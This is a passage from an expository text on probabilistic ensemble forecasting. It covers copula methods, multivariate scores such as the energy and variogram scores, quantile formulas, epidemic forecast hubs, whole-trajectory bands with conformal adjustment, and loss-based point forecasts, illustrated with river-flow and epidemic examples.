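The values in step 3 can be random draws, a stratified sample or evenly spaced quantiles. Suppose the corrected values for the river are 22, 28, 36, 48 and 62 on day 1, 22, 30, 38, 50 and 64 on day 2, and 20, 26, 32, 42 and 58 on day 3. Member A had the lowest raw flow on day 1, the highest on day 2 and the third lowest on day 3, so it gets 22, 64 and 32.

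| Member | Position among the raw members on days 1, 2, 3 | Corrected flows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 3 | 22, 64, 32 |
| B | 5, 2, 1 | 62, 30, 20 |
| C | 3, 1, 5 | 36, 22, 58 |
| D | 2, 4, 4 | 28, 50, 42 |
| E | 4, 3, 2 | 48, 38, 26 |

The chance of a flood is now 80%. The totals range only from 112 to 120, so in the corrected ensemble, low flows on the other days still offset a flood on one day. If the raw model was wrong about that offset, the correction has not fixed it.

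Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis (2025) stress in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* that ensemble copula coupling can only restore correlations already in the raw forecast. Weather models forecast on a grid, so two stations nearest to the same grid point have identical raw forecasts. Coupling therefore gives them the same rank in every member, even if one station is on a hilltop and the other in the valley below.

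The *Schaake shuffle*, which Clark and colleagues proposed in 2004, takes the order from past observations instead. The forecaster picks M historical dates, looks up the observations for every place and every following day, and arranges the corrected values in the same rank order. *COBASE*, for example, draws the dates at random from within 14 days of the same calendar date. Observed records contain the real relationship between the hilltop and the valley. *Comparison of multivariate post-processing methods using global ECMWF ensemble forecasts* (2022) points out that the method can also produce as many members as there are suitable dates.

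The shuffle's weakness is that it takes its copula from the average past and ignores today's weather. If this river usually rises and falls slowly, the historical records might have nearly equal ranks from day to day. Arranging the corrected values that way would cut the chance of a flood from 80% to 40%, even when current conditions support the weather model's forecast of one short storm. *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2015) proposes using only past dates on which the ensemble forecast resembled the current one. This requires archives of both old forecasts and observations that are large enough to contain good matches. *COBASE* (2025), which introduces a newer shuffling method, tested the older ones with about four years of reference dates, including some later than the forecast. Forecasters could not use those later dates in practice, though a service with a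 four-year archive would have as many dates to choose from.

### Scores for whole trajectories

A score that looks at one date at a time can't distinguish between any of these orderings. The *energy score* extends the CRPS to trajectories by replacing the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two trajectories, the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all dates:

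ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. With a single date it is the CRPS. A forecaster gets the best average energy score only by issuing the true joint distribution.

The *variogram score* compares differences between pairs of dates or places:

VS = Σ (|y_s − y_t|^½ − E|X_s − X_t|^½)²,

summed over the pairs s and t. If two stations always have nearly the same sea level, a forecast that lets them drift apart gets a poor score.

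Suppose the river's outcome is equally likely to be any of the five original members. Forecasting those members gives an average energy score of 15.4 and a variogram score of 4.5. Forecasting the same daily values, but with each member keeping the same rank every day, gives 21.4 and 43.3. The energy score is 39% worse and the variogram score is almost ten times as large.

However, the variogram score stays the same if 100 is added to every value of every member, or if every trajectory is turned upside down. It also responds to errors in the marginal distributions, as results from Landry and colleagues show. They corrected ECMWF forecasts of temperature and wind gusts up to five days ahead for 122 stations in western Europe, and computed the variogram score over groups of five neighbouring stations. The table gives scores for both variables together, and lower is better.

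| Method | Energy score | Local variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw members with average biases removed | 21.60 | 7.72 |
| Fitted normal distributions, then copula coupling | 18.82 | 8.14 |
| Fitted quantiles, then copula coupling | 18.60 | 6.99 |
| Linear correction of each member | 18.39 | 6.61 |
| Neural network that generates all stations together | 18.13 | 6.17 |

The methods in the first four rows all keep the rank order of the raw members, so they have the same copula, and any differences between their scores must come from the corrected values. Their variogram scores range from 6.61 to 8.14, and coupling after the normal correction gave a worse score than the raw forecasts had. Only the network in the last row could learn a new dependence. It had the best scores, but it also had the best marginal forecasts, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead came from the dependence.

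### The sea-level ensemble

The same difficulty affects the result from Howard and Barnes, whose sea-level model beat historical draws at every tide gauge but had a worse variogram score than those draws at every lead time. To find out how much the dependence between gauges contributed, they shuffled the 500 members' values separately at each gauge. This keeps each gauge's distribution but destroys any relationship between gauges, so any change in a score comes from losing that relationship.

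Shuffling changed the energy score only slightly, and barely more for the model than for the historical draws, so by this measure the model's dependence between stations added almost nothing. The model's overall result on the energy score was also positive at the shorter lead times and indistinguishable from zero at 8 and 12 weeks. Someone who checked only the CRPS and the energy score would have found little wrong.

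The variogram score changed far more, and significantly more for the model than for the historical draws. The model had therefore learned something about how the gauges move together, but its total score was still worse, and Howard and Barnes conclude that it produces the wrong joint structure. Most pairs of stations did worse than the historical draws, while some pairs in the south nearly matched them, so uniformly strengthening or weakening the correlations would not fix the model.

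The worst-scoring pair, Atlantic City and the Battery, had a correlation of 0.98. Howard and Barnes take the poor score as a sign that the model correlates the two gauges too strongly. But at that correlation, the difference between two equally variable gauges has a standard deviation only a fifth as large as either gauge's, so small errors in either marginal distribution could also worsen the score considerably. A more precise test would keep the model's values at each gauge but reorder them to match the ranks in the historical records, as the Schaake shuffle does. If the score improved, the modeled dependence between the gauges would be at fault.

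Their experiments with Lorenz-96, the simplified 40-variable model of the atmosphere, tested whether other kinds of forecast have the same problem. The table gives the ratio of variogram-score skill to CRPS skill for forecasts five days ahead.

| Ensemble | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True equations, tiny differences in the starting state | 1.02 |
| True equations, spread matched to the diffusion model's | 0.91 |
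| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Neural network without randomness, run from perturbed starting states | 0.42 to 0.58 |

The two kinds of skill needn't be equal even for a perfect forecast, so the comparison between rows matters more than the distance from 1. A linear regression fitted to the same data showed a similar pattern to the diffusion model, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one network design. Howard and Barnes argue that it affects forecasts learned from data in general and supports continued use of physics-based models. The experiment doesn't justify going that far, because their physics-based ensemble used exactly the equations that generated the outcomes, which no weather service has for the real atmosphere.

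### Pooled scores for weather models

Evidence from global weather models is more encouraging. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) introduced FGN, the design behind Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3. They trained it only on the CRPS at each location, but in most of the cases they examined, its forecasts had better joint structure than those of GenCast, a diffusion model trained explicitly on the joint distribution.

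The way the model generates each member links its values across places and times. At each six-hour step, each member gets a vector of 32 random numbers, which affects the whole globe through the same internal layers. With so few random numbers for about 87 million forecast values, the network cannot give each place its own independent error, so the easiest way to get the right spread everywhere is to learn patterns that vary together over large areas. Each member's forecast is then the starting point for its next step, which creates dependence over time.

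Researchers can test whether a forecast captures the correlation between locations by averaging a variable over a region, or taking its maximum, and computing the CRPS of the result. This is called the *pooled* CRPS. Suppose a region has 100 grid points, each with a standard deviation of 1. The regional average has a standard deviation of 0.90 if every pair of points has a correlation of 0.8, but 0.10 if the points are independent. If the true correlation is 0.8, a forecast with the right distribution at every point but no correlation would make the standard deviation of the regional average nine times too small. Rasp and colleagues use pooled scores to check WeatherNext 3's rain forecasts, and describe the joint structures that FGN produces as largely realistic.

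A pooled score, like the energy score, mixes the quality of the marginals with that of the dependence, so a model with excellent local forecasts can score best despite some errors in how places vary together. That is fine for someone who wants the regional average, but it gives less assurance about fine detail. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained on the CRPS tend to capture large-scale patterns but underrepresent small-scale variation, and it addresses this by adding a CRPS term for the strength of the variation at each spatial scale.

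The weather and sea-level results are compatible. For sea level, Howard and Barnes trained a small network on 26 years of weekly data and compared it with past records months ahead, when little is predictable. For weather, Alet and colleagues trained four networks of about 180 million parameters each and compared them with another strong forecast up to 15 days ahead. A model can represent dependence better than the forecast it is compared with and still have errors that matter to a user.

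### From sampled paths to quantiles, and back

Developers of general-purpose time-series models have mostly moved away from trajectories. The original Chronos generated each path one step at a time, feeding its own output back in. *Chronos-2* (2025) describes a successor that predicts quantiles for each date directly. A later paper with the same main title, *Chronos-2* (2026), reports that its intervals had the best calibration in 23 of 24 comparisons with other models that support extreme quantiles. It also reports forecasting 100 series in under a second on one GPU. Toto, another model family, made the same change between its first and second versions.

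The usual benchmarks score each date separately. Yao and colleagues built a benchmark that scores whole paths on 94 forecasting tasks. Its score combines the energy score, the energy score of the changes between dates, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the first crossing of a threshold. A score of 0 means a forecast did as well as simply repeating the last seasonal cycle, and higher is better.

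Models that issue only quantiles need a copula before they can take part. The best of those that Yao and colleagues tried uses the series' own history. It measures the correlation φ between successive observations and simulates

z_t = φz_{t−1} + √(1 − φ²)ε_t,

where each ε_t is a new draw from a standard normal distribution. It then converts each z_t to a rank and reads off the model's quantile at that rank. The table compares results with 32 paths per forecast, using the best treatment of the tails for each.

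| Forecast | Dependence between dates | Path score |
|---|---|---|
| PathFM, 300 million parameters | Learned by the model | 0.5458 |
| TimesFM-3 | Correlation measured from history | 0.5446 |
| Chronos-2 | Correlation measured from history | 0.5274 |
| TimesFM-3 | None | 0.4918 |
| TimesFM-3 | Equal ranks | 0.4741 |

PathFM, which generates whole paths, leads Google's TimesFM-3 by 0.001. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.013, so the two are statistically tied. The order reversed when Yao and colleagues used 32 independent paths instead of stratified ones, and the difference remained insignificant with 2,000 paths. TimesFM-3 gains about 0.05 from using a sensible copula instead of assuming independence between dates, far more than the gap between it and PathFM. For a user with a good quantile model and a long history, one measured correlation captures most of the dependence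 between dates needed to build paths.

PathFM did better than TimesFM-3 on the question about the maximum, scoring 0.523 against 0.486, but worse on the questions about the total and the first crossing.

To isolate the dependence PathFM had learned, Yao and colleagues generated 128 paths with it and regrouped the values into new paths. Each value stayed on its original date, so the marginal distributions did not change. PathFM's own grouping scored 0.552, grouping by historical correlation scored 0.532, and random grouping scored 0.467. Both gaps were statistically significant. This test is better evidence that PathFM learned useful dependence than its place in the table, because TimesFM-3's better marginal forecasts can mask a weaker copula.

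The learned dependence helps most when the history is short. When both models were given only the last 64 observations, PathFM had a statistically significant lead of 0.032. With up to 8,192 observations, its lead fell to 0.007 and was not significant. A path model is therefore more useful for a new product or a newly installed sensor than for a series with decades of data.

Directly rewarding the right dependence between dates made little difference. Adding the energy score to the last stage of PathFM's training left the path score almost unchanged, and adding scores for the mean and maximum of each path made it slightly worse.

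### Collecting trajectories from many teams

Epidemic forecasting hubs must choose whether to ask teams for quantiles or samples. Most of their forecasts have been quantiles for each week, as in the FluSight data, but hubs built on hubverse's standard can now collect samples. Shandross and colleagues count more than a dozen hubs that used hubverse's tools in 2024–25. Samples can keep the dependence between weeks, for example when each one is a whole run of a team's model.

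Samples also make combining models simpler. A hub can form a linear pool by putting all the teams' trajectories into one set, without reconstructing distributions from quantiles. Each trajectory keeps the dependence between weeks that its team's model produced. Averaging trajectories across teams by number would make no sense, because one team's trajectory 7 has no connection with another team's, and the average would blur an early peak and a late one together.

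A hub that wants a smaller pool must keep or drop whole trajectories, since choosing values separately for each week would break the paths. Users of hubverse's software therefore specify which values each team sampled jointly before it draws a subset. The software draws evenly from the teams and does not yet support unequal weights for samples.

A hub that collects only weekly quantiles can also ask teams for the probability of each possible peak week, but it has to decide to do so before they submit their forecasts. If a hospital later asks how likely admissions are to stay above its capacity for three weeks in a row, a hub with stored trajectories can estimate that probability from the share of trajectories in which it happens.

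## Reducing an ensemble to quantiles and intervals

A team that submits quantiles to a forecasting hub often computes them from its own simulated trajectories. For each date, it sorts the members' values and picks the one at the position matching each quantile level. The result depends on which quantile formula the software uses.

### Several formulas for the same quantile

A smooth distribution has exactly one 90% quantile, but a five-member ensemble has no obvious one because its empirical distribution function jumps from 80% to 100% at the highest member. *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages* (Hyndman and Fan, 1996) compares the quantile definitions that common software uses. *Sample quantiles* (2017), a guide from the statistical software company SAS, lists nine. Three round to a member's value, and six interpolate between neighbouring members.

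Each interpolating definition has a formula for the quantile's position in the sorted list, which need not be a whole number. The table gives three of the formulas from Eurostat's *Detailed algorithms*, rearranged to show the position of the quantile at level q among M members.

| Formula for the position | 90% quantile on day 1 of the river example | Position with 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + (M − 1)q | 58 (position 4.6) | 45.1 |
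| (M + 1)q | 60 (position 5.4) | 45.9 |
| (M + ⅓)q + ⅓ | 60 (position 5.1) | 45.6 |

The day 1 flows are 20, 25, 30, 55 and 60. Position 4.6 is six-tenths of the way from the fourth value to the fifth, which gives 58. Positions above 5 lie past the last member, so the software returns the highest value, 60.

The formula that gives 58 is the default in R, Julia, NumPy and SciPy, but SAS uses a different default (SAS, 2021). Two analysts with the same members can therefore report different quantiles without either making a mistake. Hyndman and Fan recommended the formula in the last row, whose estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, whatever the shape of the distribution.

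No formula can reliably estimate the 90% quantile from an ensemble of five, because the highest of five independent draws is below the true quantile 59% of the time. With 50 members, all three formulas place the 90% quantile between the 45th and 46th values. For a normal distribution, the choice of formula then changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on average, well below its standard error of 0.24 standard deviations. The choice matters more further into the tail. At the 99% level, R's default returns a value about halfway between the two highest of 50 members, which averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. The (M + 1)q formula returns the highest member, which averages 2.25. The true quantile is 2.33.

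### How often an interval contains the outcome

The position formulas are easier to choose between once it is clear what the quantiles are for. Suppose an ensemble is reliable, so the outcome is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 positions among the sorted members. The outcome is below the k-th lowest member if fewer than k members are below it, which happens in k of those positions. By the same argument, it is above the k-th highest member in another k. The interval between these two members therefore contains the outcome with probability

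(M + 1 − 2k)/(M + 1).

With 50 members, the interval from the third lowest to the third highest has a coverage of 45/51, or 88%. It contains 46 of the 50 members, or 92%, counting its endpoints, so the share of members inside an interval overstates the share of outcomes it will contain. The interval from the second lowest to the second highest member has a coverage of 92%. No symmetric interval has a coverage of exactly 90% with 50 members, but one does with 19, 39 or 59. With fewer than 19, even the full range of the members contains the outcome less than 90% of the time.

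The (M + 1)q formula matches this calculation, because the outcome falls below the k-th lowest member with probability k/(M + 1). For 50 members, it places the 5% and 95% quantiles at positions 2.55 and 48.45, and the interval between them covers close to 90% of outcomes. R's default places them at 3.45 and 47.55, and that interval covers only 86% to 87%. A tester who used the default could conclude that a perfectly reliable ensemble had too little spread. With five members, the default "90% interval" would cover only about 60% of outcomes.

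These figures are averages over many forecasts. The ends of an interval depend on which members the forecaster drew, so some intervals contain more of the predictive distribution than others. With 50 independent members and k = 3, the probability an interval contains averages 88%, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

### Why epidemic hubs asked for quantiles

The largest collection of quantile forecasts in public health came from the COVID-19 pandemic. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the hub that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models. For deaths and hospital admissions, teams could submit quantiles at 23 levels: 1%, 2.5%, every multiple of 5% from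 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. These give a median and 11 central intervals, the widest of which should contain 98% of outcomes. For cases, the hub took only seven levels, because it also accepted case forecasts for more than 3,000 counties.

Earlier challenges for flu and dengue asked teams for the probability of each of a fixed list of ranges, or bins. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain that this didn't suit COVID-19 because every team has to use the same bins, and someone has to choose sensible ones in advance. Case and death counts varied enormously between places and over time, and forecasters were working under time pressure. Quantiles adapt to the scale of each forecast, so the same 23 levels work for Wyoming and California.

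Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, add two practical reasons. Quantile files are small enough for people without experience of large datasets to handle, and the format also works for models that predict quantiles directly, without simulating trajectories. Submitted quantiles can also be more precise than quantiles estimated from submitted samples. A team that has run its model a million times can compute a 2.5% quantile almost exactly. If it submits 100 random runs instead, and the distribution is normal, a user's estimate of that quantile will have a standard error of about 27% of the distribution's standard deviation.

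Reducing an ensemble to 23 quantiles seems to lose little information about single weeks. Sherratt and colleagues studied the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub, which switched from collecting quantiles to collecting trajectories in mid-2022. Scenario projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions, such as how many people get a booster vaccine. Five modelling teams supplied up to 100 trajectories for each combination of scenario, country and outcome. The researchers summarised each model's trajectories as 23 quantiles a week, rebuilt its distributions from those quantiles and pooled the models. The result was nearly identical to a pool of the original trajectories.

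The weekly quantiles lost information about whole epidemics. In 10% of the 5,920 trajectories, the total over the projected period exceeded the previous year's, but the researchers could not have calculated this share from the weekly quantiles. Trajectories also let them give more weight to the runs that fitted new data. This narrowed the projections but rarely made them much better. The median score of the weighted projections was 0.99 times that of the unweighted ones.

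### Scoring a forecast made of quantiles

A hub that collects quantiles cannot compute the CRPS exactly, because it doesn't have the whole distribution. Many hubs use the *weighted interval score* instead, which Bracher and colleagues set out for epidemic forecasts. It builds on a score for one central interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should miss the outcome y with probability α, its *interval score* is

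(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from y to the interval, if y is outside it).

The score is higher (worse) when an interval is wide or misses the outcome. The penalty for a miss is steeper for intervals with higher nominal coverage. Each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 4 to the score of a 50% interval and 100 to the score of a 98% interval.

The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m:

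WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score k)] / (K + ½).

The made-up forecast in hubverse's documentation has a median of 3 and a 50% interval from 2 to 10, so K = 1. If the disease rate turns out to be 12, the interval score is 8 + 4 × 2 = 16, and the weighted score is (4.5 + 4)/1.5 = 5.7. If the rate is 4, the interval score is 8 and the weighted score is 1.7. A forecast consisting only of the number 3 would score its absolute error, 9 in the first case and 1 in the second.

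Splitting the score by quantile instead of by interval makes its link with the CRPS clearer. A quantile q at level τ has a penalty of 2τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above it and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if the outcome is below. For a 90% quantile, an outcome one unit above is penalized nine times as much as an outcome one unit below, and this ratio makes the true 90% quantile the best value to report. The weighted interval score is the average of these penalties over the 2K + 1 quantiles. The CRPS is their average over all levels between 0 and 1, of which the 23 levels are a sample.

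The 23 quantile levels are unevenly spaced, with four in the outermost 5% of the distribution. For a reliable, normally distributed forecast, the average CRPS is 0.56 standard deviations and the average weighted interval score from these levels is 0.50, so one model's weighted interval score is not directly comparable with another's CRPS. Bracher and colleagues applied both scores to 26 models from the 2016–17 flu season and found almost perfect agreement on which models were better.

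Neither score is very sensitive to the far tails. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, one forecast of hospital demand has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The second forecast has the better weighted interval score (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. The first has the better Ignorance score, which is based on the logarithm of the forecast probability, because its heavier tail gives 190 a slightly higher probability.

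Bracher and colleagues argue that the forecast with the better weighted interval score, centred on 80, is more useful to a hospital because it would have led the hospital to prepare more beds. They accept that the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single bad miss does great harm. A hub that collects only quantiles can't compute that score without assuming a shape for the tails. Even if the model is perfect, 2% of outcomes should fall outside the 98% interval, or about one a week across the US states and territories.

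### Quantiles do not add up

In the river example, the median flows on the three days are 30, 35 and 30, which sum to 95. The members' total flows are 110, 110, 110, 115 and 115, so the median total is 110 and no member has a total as low as 95. The daily means do sum to the mean total, 112.

The gap between 95 and 110 comes partly from high flows on one day going with low flows on others, but skewed distributions can produce such a gap even when the quantities are independent. Suppose each of ten hospitals independently has a 30% chance of an outbreak that brings ten patients, and a 70% chance of no patients. Each hospital's median is zero, so the medians sum to zero. But the chance that no hospital has an outbreak is only 2.8%, and the median total is 30 patients. Skewed distributions are common in epidemics and rainfall, so a health agency that adds up the medians of its districts will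 often greatly underestimate the total.

Other daily quantiles don't sum to the same quantile of the total either, except in special cases, such as when each ensemble member has the same rank every day. A hub that wants quantiles of totals can ask for them separately, and the US COVID-19 hub collected forecasts of cumulative deaths alongside weekly ones.

### How date-by-date percentiles hide the peak

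Charts of epidemic forecasts usually show a median line inside one or two shaded bands, drawn by joining the quantiles for each date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that these charts hide the size of the peak, which is often the part of the forecast that matters most to a government.

Their illustration is an imaginary island of one million people, cut off from the world during a pandemic. The islanders know everything about the virus except the day it will arrive. Their epidemiologists simulate the outbreak with many different starting dates, so every curve has the same shape and the same peak of more than 4,000 infections. They publish the percentiles of infections for each date. On the chart, the peak appears to be 2,000 to 3,000 infections, so the islanders prepare for that many.

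The percentiles are correct for each date. Suppose the peak is equally likely to fall on any of 100 days, and infections stay above 3,000 for 20 days around it. On any date in the middle of the period, only about 20% of the curves are above 3,000, so the 75th percentile is below 3,000. Every curve rises above the band at some point, but on different days. The same happens in the river example, where every member reaches at least 55 but the line of daily medians never rises above 35.

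Juul and colleagues looked for this effect in 500 simulated curves from Denmark's official COVID-19 forecasting work. The curves showed daily hospital admissions from 5 May to 1 October 2020 if Danes stopped social distancing. For 67% of them, the peak was above the 75th percentile for the day it occurred. The share was 54% in a set of curves that assumed a moderate response and 38% in a set that assumed a best-case response.

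If the curves never crossed, the share would be 25%. When they cross, the share is likely to be higher because a peak is a curve's highest point. The three figures measure how misleading the usual chart is for someone reading off the peak. They are not evidence that the Danish forecasts were wrong, because the comparison involves no real admissions. Averaging has a similar effect, and *Estimating Consensus Epidemic Trajectories via a Constrained Power Fréchet Mean* (2026) shows date-by-date means and medians that are too flat and have several false peaks.

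### Ranking whole curves and counting scenarios

As a replacement, Juul and colleagues propose *curve box plots*, which rank entire curves from central to extreme and shade the area that the central ones span. Their main ranking method works as follows:

1. Draw a number of curves at random from the ensemble.
2. Find their envelope, the area between the lowest and highest drawn value on each date.
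3. Give a point to every curve in the ensemble that stays inside the envelope on all dates.
4. Repeat many times, and rank the curves by their points.
5. Shade the envelope of the top half, or of the top 90%.

For the Danish curves, they drew 50 at a time and repeated this 100 times. The river example has only five members, so we can check all ten ways to draw three of them. Member E stays inside the envelope of the drawn members in nine draws and D in eight, while A, B and C each stay inside only in the six draws that include them. The envelope of D and E, the two most central members, runs from 25 to 55 on day 1, 35 to 55 on day 2 and 25 to 35 on day 3. Unlike the line of medians, it reaches the flood level.

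Curves can be ranked in several ways. Under the rule above, a curve that leaves the envelope for one day gets no point, so curves with unusual shapes rank lowest. Juul and colleagues also describe a rule that gives a curve credit for each date it spends inside the envelope, with the credit halving every seven days so that the near future counts most. Another rule ranks curves by their peaks and treats the median peak as the most central. They say the merits of each rule still need study. Different rules produce different shaded areas from the same ensemble, so anyone publishing a chart should state which rule they used.

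Any band also leaves out how values combine within it. A river that stayed at the top of the D and E envelope would flow at 55, 55 and 35, a total of 145, but no member totals more than 115 or floods on more than one day. A user with a specific question does better to count the members that meet the condition of interest. Juul and colleagues present such counts as a heat map, with consecutive days on one axis and daily admissions on the other. Each point shows the share of curves with at least that many admissions a day for at least that many days in a row. For the Danish curves, the chance of at least 400 admissions a day for 40 days was below 1%.

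### A band for the whole trajectory

Some users need a band with a stated chance of containing the entire path. For example, an engineer may want to know that a server's load will stay within certain limits for the next 24 hours. Separate 90% intervals for each date do not provide such a band. Over seven days, all the outcomes fall inside their intervals 48% of the time if the days are independent, and 90% of the time if the outcome has the same rank in its forecast distribution every day. The lowest possible figure is 30%.

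Perez-Diaz and colleagues give a method for building such a band from trajectories:

1. For each date k, compute a centre mₖ and a scale sₖ from the members, such as their mean and standard deviation.
2. For each member, compute its distance from the centre on every date, divide by that date's scale, and keep the largest result. This is the member's largest standardised deviation, d.
3. Choose c so that the required share of members, say 90%, have d no larger than c.
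4. Issue the band from mₖ − c·sₖ to mₖ + c·sₖ for every date.

In the river example, the largest standardised deviations are 0.88 for D, 0.93 for E, 1.18 for A, 1.21 for B and 1.67 for C. A band meant to hold 80% of the members has c = 1.21. It runs from 16 to 60 on day 1, 20 to 60 on day 2 and 15 to 53 on day 3. Only C leaves the band, with a flow of 60 on day 3.

The method estimates the dependence between dates from the ensemble members. If the values on seven dates were independent and normally distributed, a 90% band covering all seven would need c = 2.43, compared with 1.64 for a single date. If each member had the same rank on every date, c = 1.64 would be enough for all seven.

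A user who has only quantiles can still build a conservative band for the whole path by dividing the allowed miss probability among the dates. With four weeks, the weekly 98% intervals together contain the whole path at least 92% of the time, however the weeks depend on one another, provided the intervals are right. With this method, a 90% band over seven dates needs the 0.7% and 99.3% quantiles, which lie outside the 23 levels. Another option is to train a neural network to output the band directly, as *The Simulacrum* (2026) proposes. The band would then have the right coverage on average over the kinds of series in the training data.

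A band built from ensemble members can be too narrow for two reasons. First, the members are used to compute the band's centre and scale, so they fit the band slightly better than a new trajectory would. This effect is small for large ensembles, and computing the centre and scale from half the members and the deviations from the other half removes it. Second, the ensemble may not represent the real uncertainty.

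*A Flexible Pipeline for Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Paths* (2019) built bands from simulated storm tracks that were meant to contain 90% of real tracks. In one of the better versions, the median storm had 88% of its track points inside the band, but only 44% of storms had their full track inside. Coverage was correct when storms from the same simulator were used in place of real ones, which suggests that the shortfall came from the simulator and not from how the bands were constructed.

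### Adjusting a band with past forecasts

Split conformal prediction, which can put an interval around a point forecast, can also correct the width of a band for the whole trajectory. It keeps the ensemble's centre and scale but takes c from past outcomes instead of from the members:

1. Set aside n past forecasts that played no part in building the model.
2. For each one, compute the largest standardised deviation of the outcome, using that forecast's own centre and scale.
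3. Sort these n values. For 90% coverage, take c from position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Apply this c to the new forecast.

With 99 past forecasts, c is the 90th smallest of their deviations. If the new case is exchangeable with the past ones, its deviation is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than c with a probability of at least 90%. The same argument gives the coverage of an interval between two members, with past cases here in place of members. The ensemble therefore doesn't have to be reliable. If its spread on each date is half what it should be, a normal 90% interval covers only 59% of outcomes. The past deviations are then twice as large as the ensemble implies, so c roughly doubles and restores the coverage.

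*Think Before You Forecast* (2026) tested bands of this kind on forecasts of 96 time steps from four pretrained models, using six public datasets that include household energy use and the weather in Beijing. The bands were meant to contain 90% of whole paths. With a constant scale, they contained 88.3% to 89.5%. When the scale varied from forecast to forecast, based on the model's set of candidate forecasts, they contained 90.0% to 90.2% but were 17% to 21% wider.

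The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. If a fifth of days are stormy, a band that contains 95% of paths in calm weather and 70% in storms would have exactly 90% coverage overall. With 99 past cases, a 90% band's long-run coverage would typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, and a 99% band requires at least 99 past cases.

Exchangeability between past and future cases is also a strong assumption. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) assumes that whole trajectories are exchangeable, but allows any dependence between the dates within each one. Exchangeability is plausible for many separate objects of the same kind, but harder to defend for successive forecasts of one river or one epidemic, because errors persist from one forecast to the next and, in an epidemic, a new virus variant can make all past errors unrepresentative.

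A single factor c also can't correct errors that grow with lead time. In the FluSight challenge, 95% coverage got worse at longer horizons for most models and for their combination, according to a summary by Signature Science, whose staff have taken part in US forecasting hubs. If an ensemble's spread is right in week 1 and too small in week 4, using one factor for both will make the band too wide in week 1 and may leave it too narrow in week 4. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest scaling the errors separately for each lead time, which again requires past forecasts.

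As with intervals around a point forecast, correct coverage doesn't guarantee correct probabilities for particular events. All the misses might be above the band, for example, which would matter a lot to a town at risk of flooding. The adjustment also doesn't change the ensemble members. If the spread is too small and 5% of the members exceed the flood level, counting them will still give a probability of 5% after the band is widened.

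## Reducing an ensemble to a mean or a few representative members

Bands and quantiles still leave the user with a range of values. A newspaper may have room for one number, a flood model may accept only one rainfall forecast, and a power company may have enough computing time to plan for ten scenarios but not a thousand. These users have to reduce the ensemble further.

### The best single number depends on the loss

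A *loss function* assigns a penalty to each combination of forecast and outcome. A forecaster can average the loss of each candidate number over the members and issue the number with the lowest average. On day 1 of the river example, the members are 20, 25, 30, 55 and 60, and the best number could be anything from 25 to 55, depending on the loss function.

| Loss | Best single number | Day 1 of the river example |
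|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 38 |
| Absolute error | Median | 30 |
| Absolute error as a percentage of the outcome | A median that gives low outcomes more weight | 25 |
| 3 for each unit too low, 1 for each unit too high | 75% quantile | 55 |

The last row follows a general rule. If the loss is a for each unit the forecast is too low and b for each unit it is too high, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the quantile at level a/(a + b). A reservoir operator for whom a unit of unexpected water does three times as much harm as a unit of storage emptied unnecessarily should therefore plan for the 0.75 quantile, which is 55.

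A score that doesn't match the quantity being forecast can rank forecasters absurdly. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the true distribution forecast its mean each day, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price was usually far below its mean. Forecasting the median of the true distribution would have given an absolute error of 0.86. Under absolute percentage error, the best strategy was to forecast a number barely above zero every day, yet 44% to 52% of respondents in three business surveys that Gneiting cites used this measure. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the score in advance or asking them for a specific quantity,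 such as the mean.

### Why the mean has a smaller error than a member

In a reliable ensemble whose distribution has variance σ², each member and the outcome are independent draws from it, so a member's expected squared error is 2σ². By the spread–error relation, the mean of M members has an expected squared error of σ²(M + 1)/M. Its root-mean-square error is smaller than a single member's by a factor of √(2M/(M + 1)). This factor is 1.29 for five members, 1.34 for nine and 1.40 for 50, and it approaches √2, or about 1.41, as the ensemble grows.

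McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, checked this on a neural network that imitates the global atmosphere. In nine-member forecasts five days ahead, the ratio of a single member's error to the ensemble mean's error was within 1% of 1.34. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of the flow about 5.5 km up, a single member had an error of 63 metres. An older version of the model, which gives one forecast and was trained on squared error, had an error of 40 metres. A single member's error was therefore more than 50% larger than the older model's, but the error of the nine-member mean was only 17% larger. McGibbon and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to shorter training.

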